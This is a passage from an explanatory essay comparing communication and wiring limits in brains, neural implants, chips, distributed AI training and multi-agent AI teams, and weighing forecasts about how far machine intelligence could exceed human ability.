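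The count understates what electronics could do in other ways. Cortical axons can sustain about seven impulses per second, so one wire could carry the impulses of a great many axons in turn. The bottleneck is getting signals in and out of the tissue. One electrode could also send its signal to many stimulating electrodes at once, which would give a neuron more distant targets than its own axon reaches.

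The connections between individual pairs of brain areas may be a better standard for an implant than the whole callosum. By Rosen and Halgren's rough estimates, the 512 links of a present-day device would amount to 8 percent of the axons that typically join two areas of the same hemisphere, and 39 percent of those that join areas in opposite hemispheres. If human reasoning depends heavily on a few thin pathways, a useful implant might need only thousands of links instead of millions. This possibility is a reasonable argument for testing small numbers of links first, although nobody has identified which pathways would be worth strengthening.

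### Artificial links in animals

Researchers have already built prosthetic connections on a very small scale. In 2006, Andrew Jackson, Jaideep Mavoori and Eberhard Fetz connected two sites in the motor cortex of freely moving monkeys. Each time a neuron fired at the first site, an implant stimulated the second. After a day or more, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those from the second, and in some cases the change lasted over a week after the link was turned off. Sites outside the link didn't change. An artificial connection can therefore alter the brain's own wiring, but the experiment didn't test whether the monkeys could do anything new.

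David Guggenmos and colleagues used a similar link in 2013 to treat rats with damage to the motor cortex. The implant detected impulses in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and stimulated the area that processes touch. Within two weeks the rats could reach and grasp about as well as before the injury. The link replaced a connection that healthy rats already have, so the result is evidence that an implant can help repair a damaged brain, but a healthy brain might gain nothing from an extra link.

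Links between brains have carried very little information. In 2013, Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues trained one rat to choose between two levers, converted activity in its motor cortex into electrical pulses, and delivered them to the cortex of a second rat. The second rat chose the matching lever in about 60 to 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 70 percent accuracy, each trial conveys about an eighth of a bit.

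Experiments on humans have not used surgery. In a 2019 study by Linxing Jiang and colleagues, two people watched a game resembling Tetris and decided whether a block should turn. Electrodes on the scalp read their decisions, and magnetic pulses to a third person's head conveyed them by producing a flash of light for yes and no flash for no. Five groups of three averaged 81 percent accuracy. The players could have exchanged the same information faster by speaking.

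Durability is also a problem for a permanent link. The eight neurons in the study of flexible electrodes gave stable signals before and after 2,000 to 5,000 pulses. At seven pulses per second, an artificial axon would deliver 5,000 pulses in about 12 minutes, and more than 200 million in a year.

### Grafted neurons

Transplanted neurons grow their own axons and synapses, which makes them less crude than electrodes in some ways. In 2016, Falkner and colleagues showed that these neurons can join an adult circuit. They killed some of the neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and replaced them with neurons from mouse embryos. The new cells matured within one to two months, received input from the same regions as ordinary neurons there, and eventually responded to visual patterns in much the same way.

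Omer Revah and colleagues (Stanford, 2022) transplanted human cortical organoids, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells in a dish, into the brains of newborn rats whose immune systems wouldn't reject them. The grafts grew to fill about a third of a hemisphere, and some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. When the team repeatedly used light to activate the human cells shortly before water became available, the rats learned to lick for water in response to the activation, so signals from the graft could influence behavior.

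Neither experiment made an animal smarter. One replaced lost cells, and in the other the graft took up space that rat tissue would have filled. Xiaoning Han and colleagues came closest to a gain in 2013, when they transplanted human glial precursor cells into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned faster than controls in several tests. The transplant added no neurons or long-distance connections, so the result suggests that changes at the synapse can improve learning without easing a wiring limit.

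### Harm from wrong connections

A brain with too few neurons may work better than one whose neurons connect to the wrong cells. After an injury to the facial nerve, regrowing axons sometimes reach the wrong muscles, so that an eye closes whenever the person smiles. In the cortex, a bad connection could add noise, disturb a skill or help start a seizure. Grafts carry a similar risk. When Curt Freed and colleagues transplanted embryonic neurons into people with Parkinson's disease, about 15 percent later developed uncontrolled movements, although misplaced connections may not have been the cause.

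The usual reply is that the brain can learn what new signals mean if they are introduced gradually enough. Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes activating a few links at a time. Sotala and Valpola expect integration to take at least days, and more likely months or years, because each area would have to learn which of its own inputs the new signals predict. Benson-Tilsen also suggests finding stimulating electrodes that the brain ignores and giving them signals from another source.

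Existing implants don't provide much support for this reply. In Card and colleagues' system, software continuously adjusted to slow changes in the participant's neural activity, so the computer did much of the adapting. In Jackson's monkeys, the cortex did adapt to an artificial link, but apparently because the two linked sites kept firing together, whether or not the link was useful. A harmful link might therefore strengthen in the same way. Gradual training seems safer with electrodes, which a doctor can switch off, than with a graft whose axons have already spread through the brain.

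### Delay, links and skull volume

Delay is the limit that electronics could most clearly relax. A wire would remove nearly all of the 20 milliseconds that a signal takes to travel 10 centimeters along a typical long axon. Benson-Tilsen's figure of only a few milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres is realistic for the thickest fibers but too short for most. The gain in speed would depend on relaying each impulse directly. The speech decoder in Card and colleagues' study produces an output every 80 milliseconds, which is longer than the biological delay it would replace.

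The number of links is harder to increase, because present devices could add only a few hundred to the brain's hundreds of millions. These additions could make a noticeable difference only where a few links matter a great deal.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that long axons might shrink if the brain came to rely on artificial links, leaving room in the skull for new neurons. If white matter makes up 40 percent of the cortex, even replacing all of it with wires outside the brain would leave room for only about 1.7 times as much gray matter, and would mean replacing far more axons than the callosum contains. Skull volume would not limit the size of an exocortex, but everything it contributed would have to pass through the same scarce connections.

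Implants have improved memory in at least one experiment. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues studied a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They stimulated the hippocampus with firing patterns that a computer model had derived from the patients' own recordings, and the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 percent. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memory, so the gain may not carry over to healthy people.

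No implant or graft has raised a person's general intelligence. In IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026), Elon Musk says Neuralink's implants will augment intelligence "at some point." The lack of a gain so far is weak evidence about whether one is possible, because the current trials aim to restore speech and movement, mostly through the motor cortex, and don't test whether extra connections improve reasoning.

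## Interconnection limits in chips, data centers and groups of AI agents

A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but the wires that carry signals between its parts still take up room. Moioli, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosciences and 6G*, cite estimates that wiring fills 40 to 60 percent of the brain's volume and up to 90 percent of a microchip's. If the demands of long connections stop brains from gaining ability as they grow, larger computers might run into the same problem. Engineers can study it more directly than anatomists can, because they know what each wire carries and can time the signals.

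### Rent's rule

In the 1960s an IBM engineer named E. F. Rent noticed that the number of connections leaving a block of circuitry increases as a power of the number of components inside it. Engineers now call this Rent's rule:

C = k·N^p

Here N is the number of components in the block, C is the number of connections that cross its boundary, k is the average number of connections per component, and p is the Rent exponent, which lies between 0 and 1. The number of outside connections doesn't depend on the block's size when p is 0, and grows in proportion to it when p is 1. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes the rule as an observation with no underlying theory, though it holds roughly for almost every system in which anyone has measured it.

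The exponent matters because connections have to pass through the block's boundary. In three dimensions the boundary is a surface and the neutral exponent is 2/3, as it is for cortical surface against volume. Above 2/3, connections crowd together at the surface as the block grows. On a flat chip the boundary is a line, so the neutral exponent is 1/2.

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, compared a chip circuit with the nervous system of a roundworm and two maps of the human brain. They measured the exponent in two ways. For the wiring-diagram exponent, they used software that split each network repeatedly, cutting as few links as it could and ignoring the units' physical positions. For the layout exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes of random size over the physical network and counted the links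 crossing each box's sides.

| Network | Units | Wiring-diagram exponent | Layout exponent | Neutral exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 440 circuit elements | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Roundworm | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Human brain, from gray-matter volumes | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Human brain, from diffusion scans | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

All the exponents are above neutral. With an exponent of 0.78, a block of brain with 1,000 times as many units would have about 220 times as many outgoing links but only 100 times the surface area. The two exponents are close together when a layout wastes little wire, and by that measure the brains waste less than the chip.

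Bassett and colleagues also rewired each network to make its links as short as possible. In the 1,000-region brain map, this cut the average link length by about half, but the rewired network was simpler than an ordinary three-dimensional grid. They conclude that brains and chips both have extra wire because it allows a richer pattern of connections. There is some evidence that the richer pattern is useful in chips, since high-performance processors have higher Rent exponents than memory chips, but its usefulness in brains is an inference.

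The human exponents also predicted fairly well how white matter grows with gray matter across the mammals that Bush and Allman measured. But Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation and the folding rule fit such volumes too, so this match doesn't show that Rent's rule is the cause. *The fractal brain* leaves open whether the rule applies to the mammalian neocortex at all. The brain maps show connections between regions, not neurons, and the chip was a tiny test circuit from the 1980s.

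Even if brains and chips both follow Rent's rule, they don't necessarily have the same size limit. The rule gives the number of connections a larger block needs, but not a size at which the block stops working. Chip designers have dealt with crowded wiring by stacking layers of wire above the transistors.

### Axons, light and clock speed

Fast axons carry signals at roughly 10 to 100 meters per second, and thin ones are slower. Light in an optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second. At 10 meters per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters wide. In that time, light in a fiber travels 3,000 kilometers, about the distance from Chicago to San Francisco.

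In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this difference to estimate how large a system could be if any two of its parts had to be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. By his calculation, a brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic meters, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

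His figure for brains is more than 30 times Hofman's 3,500 cubic centimeters because he assumes that every axon conducts at 120 meters per second. At 10 meters per second, the same requirement gives a sphere 5 centimeters across, which is smaller than a rhesus monkey's brain. The calculation shows how much faster electronics is, but it is almost no help in estimating the size at which brains should stop growing.

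Computers also work much faster than neurons, so delay becomes a problem again. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes one cycle in a nanosecond, during which light in a fiber travels only about 20 centimeters. The table uses Bostrom's figures of 200 impulses per second for a neuron at its peak and 2 billion cycles per second for a processor.

| Signal path | Travel time | Cycles that pass meanwhile |
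|---|---|---|
| 15 cm across a brain, at 10 m/s | 15 milliseconds | 3 |
| 15 cm between two chips | 0.75 nanoseconds | 1.5 |
| 100 m across a data center | 0.5 microseconds | 1,000 |
| 3,000 km between two data centers | 15 milliseconds | 30 million |

If a neural impulse counts as one cycle, a signal takes hundreds of times as many cycles to cross a data center as to cross a brain. The comparison is loose because an impulse and a processor cycle do different amounts of work, but a processor could do a lot of computation in the time it spends waiting for an answer from the far end of the building.

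Most of the delay in sending data between chips comes from steps other than the signal's travel. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that a single message between machines takes about 1 microsecond, even on a network built for speed. A typical exchange among eight graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) in one machine takes about 10 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 2 kilometers through fiber.

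### How chips share a training run

The largest AI models need tens of thousands of GPUs to train in a reasonable time. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the software calculates a small correction to every weight. Engineers can divide this work among the GPUs in four ways, and large training runs combine them.

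| Method | What the GPUs divide | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The text, with a copy of the model for each group of GPUs | Corrections to all the weights, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside a layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output of each group of layers, passed to the next |
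| Expert parallelism | Alternative parts of a layer, called experts | Each token's data, sent to the expert that will process it |

When data parallelism uses many copies of a model, each copy has to receive nearly two numbers per weight at every step. Doubling the number of copies halves the computation each one does but leaves the amount of data it receives about the same. As engineers add copies, the GPUs eventually spend more time waiting for corrections than computing them.

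Pipeline parallelism sends less data but can leave GPUs idle while they wait for work from other stages. With eight stages and a batch cut into eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves each stage idle for 47 percent of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 18 percent, and newer schedules can eliminate the idle time. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which GPUs process less efficiently. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it has to reuse each number many times to stay busy.

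The same geometry underlies these limits and Rent's rule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a GPU's share of a matrix multiplication as a rectangular block whose volume represents the computation and whose surface represents the data. A cube needs the least data for a given amount of computation. If engineers cut each cube into eight smaller cubes to use eight times as many GPUs, each GPU does an eighth of the computation but moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per calculation.

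Larger batches would make the blocks bigger, but they help only up to a point. More text per step makes each correction more accurate, and beyond the critical batch size, extra accuracy helps little. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step at the critical size makes half as much progress as a step with unlimited text. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice the computation produces only a third more progress.

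### Where communication limits training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a given training run among GPUs. They estimate that a three-month run on H100s can reach about 2×10^28 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations on numbers, before GPU utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain, their threshold for a noticeable drop. That is roughly 100 times the size of the largest run at the time.

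Beyond that size, extra GPUs bring diminishing returns. In a typical case, utilization falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs would run at half the utilization and do four times the work.

At about 2×10^31 FLOP there is an actual ceiling, which comes from delay. With round numbers from their paper, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications per step, one after another. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
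2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 9×10^15 tokens.
4. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model with about 4.4×10^14 weights.
5. Training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 2×10^31 in total.

The calculation doesn't include the number of GPUs, so buying more can't raise the limit. The limit has the same form as the constant-delay ceiling for brains, with the three-month deadline in place of the longest delay a brain can tolerate. A developer willing to wait six months could do a run four times as large.

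The estimates are also very sensitive to the assumptions, because several quantities enter the formula squared. Cutting the latency per multiplication to a tenth would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. The biggest uncertainty is how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it rises with the 1/6 power of training compute, but DeepSeek's developers reported a power of about 1/3. With that value, utilization stays high up to about 3×10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. They trust their simpler formulas only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

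Money would probably run out before latency became the limit. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

The utilization threshold is a nearer concern. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach it in about three years if training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year. On that trend, the largest run in late 2026 would use about 2×10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Their baseline has eight GPUs in each fast local network, but Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72. In their simulations, a fast network covering every GPU raised the threshold to about 4×10^29 FLOP, so larger local networks should raise it at least part of the way to that level.

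The model also assumes that GPUs never fail. This is a serious omission, because failures would be constant in a run on millions of chips.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small program called a router sends each token to one or a few of the experts in a layer, and the other experts don't process it. The model can therefore have many more weights without a matching increase in computation per token. This design is the closest thing in machine learning to the modular brain networks described earlier, since most parts of the model don't need to exchange data for most tokens.

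But splitting a layer into experts also splits the batch. With 64 experts and evenly distributed tokens, each expert processes only a sixty-fourth of the text, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and it moves more data per calculation. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a model with 64 experts can train at a larger scale than an ordinary one only if its batch can grow more than eightfold. They found no good evidence on whether the batch can grow that much.

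In the full simulation, mixture-of-experts models on H100s reach about 7×10^28 FLOP before utilization falls, 3.5 times the figure for ordinary models, but on the older V100 they do slightly worse. Both results assume that each token goes to a single expert and that every expert gets an equal share of the work. Routing a token to several experts, as many models do, requires extra communication to combine the experts' outputs.

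So experts save computation, and how much they ease the communication limit is less clear.

### Training with fewer exchanges

A method called DiLoCo reduces communication more directly. Several groups of GPUs, called learners, each train their own copy of the model on different text for many steps, then combine their updates and continue from the result. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the data they exchange to a hundredth.

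*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that, for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, DiLoCo gave better predictions than ordinary data-parallel training while cutting total communication by a factor of more than 100. This is surprising, because one might expect the copies to drift apart and make the final model worse. These models are small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the advantage continues at the largest scales.

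The savings matter most for training across several sites. Suppose two data centers 3,000 kilometers apart train a model with 100 billion weights, stored as two bytes each. Each site receives about 200 gigabytes every time they synchronize. On a line that carries a trillion bits per second, this takes 1.6 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the 15 milliseconds light takes to make the trip. The bisection bandwidth between the sites is therefore the bottleneck, and distance hardly matters. If they synchronize every 100 steps, the transfer averages only 16 milliseconds per step.

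All 200 gigabytes would still arrive in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, which also lowers the peak load. Learners can keep training while a fragment is in transit, with little loss of quality if the delay is short.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, deals with chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In ordinary training, every chip must then wait. In the decoupled version, a central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text, and a learner that breaks down catches up later.

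The Google team simulated how much of the cluster's time would go to useful work:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One learner that stops at every failure | 72% | 18% |
| One learner that continues on the remaining chips | 88% | 40% |
| 16 decoupled learners | 99% | 86% |

The team simulated the failures, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips. The team reports that the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The benefit resembles the resilience that Puxeddu and colleagues suggested modular brains have.

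DiLoCo and its successors reduce the traffic between copies of a model. The GPUs running each copy still have to work through the layers in order and exchange partial results over a fast network. The latency ceiling therefore remains, unless using many copies also lets each step process more text without waste.

### When more agents help

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser. Developers can set several agents to work on one task, but the agents must then share what they find. Human teams have the same difficulty. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because communication takes up so much of the team's time.

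*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison described here, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined coordination with debate. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total budget.

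The table shows the single agent's average score on each set of tasks, and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
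| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

The average effect across all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, but the effect varied enormously. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each action depended on the one before. A single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe and moving the materials into place. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the crafting agent was needed.

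Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. In the office tasks, however, decentralized teams improved on a single agent's score of 63 percent. The 45 percent figure is also uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Teams plausibly have less to gain when one agent already does well, but 45 percent shouldn't be taken as a constant.

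Communication increased quickly with team size. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a power law in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. They conclude that a fixed budget imposes a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning.

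Kim and colleagues' results don't support such a low ceiling in general. When they tested teams of up to nine agents on web research, one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. The experiment also made agents divide a small fixed budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, whereas developers usually add agents to spend more tokens. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models may coordinate better or need to coordinate less.

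Teams did clearly better when agents checked each other's work. Centralized teams succeeded on 46 percent of tasks overall, compared with 37 percent for independent teams, which lacked this checking, and 47 percent for single agents. The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. Independent teams failed at only about 1.2 times the rate of single agents.

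*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept increasing. A team of about eight is therefore cheapest per agent, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best software, and a developer with a larger budget might reasonably choose a larger team.

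### How far the comparison with white matter goes

As chips, data centers and agent teams grow, communication takes more resources, as it does in brains. Keeping most of it local saves a lot of those resources. The financial-analysis teams did well for much the same reason that a modular network does. Each part could finish most of its work before reporting to the others.

White matter competes with gray matter for a limited volume, whereas a company that needs more cable can put up another building. Bostrom describes computer hardware as "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits." This is true of the total amount of hardware, but the latency ceiling may prevent a single training run from using all of it.

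Engineers can also change how a cluster uses its connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulator selects a new way to divide the work for each model, and a real cluster can use the same cables for tensor parallelism in one run and pipeline parallelism in the next. An adult brain can strengthen or weaken synapses, but it can't reroute its long fibers for each new problem.

Machine memory can be kept apart from the processor that uses it, so one agent can save its findings in a file that all the others can open. They still have to read it, and Kim and colleagues point out that agents lose information when they compress their reasoning into messages. Sharing a model's internal numbers directly might avoid some of this loss. If that worked well, the overhead measured in current teams would be a poor guide to the overhead in later ones.

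The largest difference from brains is probably that AI programs can be copied. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each gets what any of them learned in the past hour. DiLoCo already does something similar during training by merging the weights of copies trained on different text. Nobody can average the synapses of two brains, so distant parts of a brain have to stay connected to learn from each other.

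Copies of an AI agent are most useful when there are many separate tasks, or one task that divides easily. When each step depends on the last, extra copies may only hinder the work, as they did in Minecraft.

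## Forecasts that rest on a ceiling for brains

Some writers conclude from the physical limits on brains that intelligence is already close to its maximum. Others expect machines to go far beyond people because those limits don't apply to machines. Both groups mostly have their facts about neurons and chips right. Their reasoning is usually weakest where they infer ability from a physical quantity, such as the width of an axon or the energy an operation uses.

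### Diminishing returns from neurons

Douglas Fox argued in Scientific American in 2011 that physics may prevent the human brain from becoming much more powerful. His argument has three premises:

1. A brain can become more powerful by growing, by adding connections, by sending faster signals or by packing in smaller neurons.
2. Each of these changes costs energy or space, slows signals down or makes them less reliable.
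3. Evolution has to work with the kinds of neurons it already has.

Fox concludes that further changes would soon run into physical limits, probably as diminishing returns. Doubling the width of an axon, for example, doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent, according to Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Shrinking axons makes them fire by accident more often. Fox reports that the thinnest ones probably already do so about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Larger brains do have some economies of scale, because each signal can take more routes and so carries more information. But Balasubramanian thinks it "very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells.

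The main objection is that all three premises are also true of chimpanzees. Their axons are as noisy as ours and use as much energy, yet a primate brain about three and a half times as large, with the same kinds of cells, produced language and science. Applying Fox's reasoning to our common ancestor would have badly underestimated what a larger brain could do. Fox could reply that language was a one-time gain and that most of the later gains came from culture. That may be right, but we can't tell from the physics of axons.

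*why do people think humans are stupid* takes the objection further. On an evolutionary timescale, people built civilizations almost as soon as the smartest of them could, so humans may be close to the minimum intelligence needed to do it. The essay compares us to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach. This is a good reason not to treat the human level as a natural maximum, but it doesn't show how far intelligence could rise above ours, since the first species to cross a threshold could still be near a ceiling.

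Fox himself describes evidence that brains of the same size can be better or worse connected. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas had higher IQs. Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that, among 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These are only correlations, and the second sample was small. But if better integration does raise ability, evolution or an engineer could improve a brain without making it larger.

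Diminishing returns also matter less when adding capacity has smaller drawbacks. In animals, extra neurons require more food and slow development. A company that buys chips and electricity might keep adding computing power long after natural selection would have stopped favoring more neurons.

### Limits that belong to biology

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) concludes that digital minds, meaning any minds that run on computers, could become much more capable than people, which is nearly the opposite of Fox's conclusion. He argues that a digital mind can move to better hardware, while a person can't drastically upgrade a brain. If some amount of hardware is enough to match a human brain, any more gives the digital mind an advantage.

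Part of the advantage would come from speed. A mind that runs 10 percent faster than another gains more than a month of thinking time each year. Adding processors is less reliable, because some steps have to wait for others. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show how much this matters:

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that processors can divide among themselves and n is the number of processors. If they can divide 95 percent of it, 1,000 processors finish the job about 20 times faster than one, and adding more can never raise the speedup above 20. Extra processors may still let a mind handle a larger problem in the same time.

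Sotala suggests that this could work like a larger working memory and make a mind more intelligent in general. His evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in people and across species. This is weak support for a claim about computers, because the correlation is weak even among people and no one knows whether extra processors would act like extra brain tissue.

Bostrom's list of computers' hardware advantages over brains, which AI Impacts reproduces, includes more than signal speed. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and a computer could hold far more. Neurons are unreliable, so brains need several to represent a single piece of information dependably. Neurons are also slow, so a brain can't perform much more than about 100 sequential steps in under a second.

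Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quantify the difference in speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about 100 times a second. If a computer needed 1,000 switching operations in a row to do the work of one neural impulse, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times as fast as the neuron.

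This calculation gives the speed of the parts, but a whole system can be much slower, as Jacob Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay about the physical limits of brains and computers. By his estimate, one GPU from 2021 could do about as many operations per second as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the brain's connections. About 1,000 GPUs could hold them. Together they could run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, rather than one copy 1,000 times faster.

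Yudkowsky and Soares say their figure illustrates what physics allows and doesn't predict how many operations it would take to simulate a neuron. They also think a strong advantage in one or two of the listed respects might be decisive. Their argument shows that a limit on axons or skulls isn't a limit on machines, but it leaves open how much ability each extra chip would add. Machines also have communication limits of their own.

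### Energy efficiency and the speed of takeoff

Cannell uses physical limits to forecast the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The brain is close to the practical limit on how much a conventional computer can do with a given amount of energy.
2. Computer chips are approaching the same limit.
3. By the time AI matches the brain, engineers will therefore have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware.

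Cannell concludes that takeoff will be slower than many people fear. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could still improve about a million-fold after AI matched the brain. He estimates that this improvement would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and much less if AI did the engineering.

Cannell's case for the first premise begins with Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. He argues that a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times as much, and that a wire uses about 1 electronvolt for every nanometer a bit travels. On these assumptions, the brain's wiring needs up to about 1 watt. He estimates that its synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt, because each one uses about 100,000 charged particles to do something like a multiplication.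 By his figures the brain runs on about 10 watts, so he puts it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit, even if the bit is very reliable. Moving a bit also requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. By DaemonicSigil's calculation, the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for the analog method that Cannell attributes to synapses.

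Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose this energy as they run, as brains and present-day chips do. Reversible computers, which would avoid most of the loss, may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it now depends on what engineers will manage to build, which can't be worked out from thermodynamics.

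Evolution may have made the brain about as energy-efficient as it could with cells and still have left it far from the physical minimum. That would reconcile the views of two physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimized the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of it.

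In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. More than 100 technical comments followed, and other donors added to the prize money. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, who received $150 each: DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Steven Byrnes and Ege Erdil. Erdil later co-wrote the study of data movement in AI training. Gietelink Oldenziel chose the winners for their new technical arguments and described his judgment as a layman's.

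One commenter checked Cannell's lower bound against a real cable. When a 1-watt signal enters 100 meters of thick coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the other 0.906 watts become heat. In theory the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per bit per millimeter. Cannell's bound was about 10 femtojoules, some 200 times as much. A thick cable is very different from the tiny wires on a chip, but the example shows that the bound doesn't apply to all wires.

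In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes explains why chip wires lose so much energy. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because energy loss rises with the square of voltage, their wires lose roughly 500,000 times more energy than necessary. Engineers could avoid this with billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch, but Byrnes doubts either will reach commercial chips soon.

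The debate left Gietelink Oldenziel "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position, although he still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair, since Cannell may be right that chips won't become vastly more efficient soon, but his derivation doesn't show that such gains are physically impossible.

### Energy per operation and total ability

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, his figures limit the work a computer can do per joule, not the number of joules it can use. A brain has to run on about 10 watts because its energy comes from food. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses ten million times as much power.

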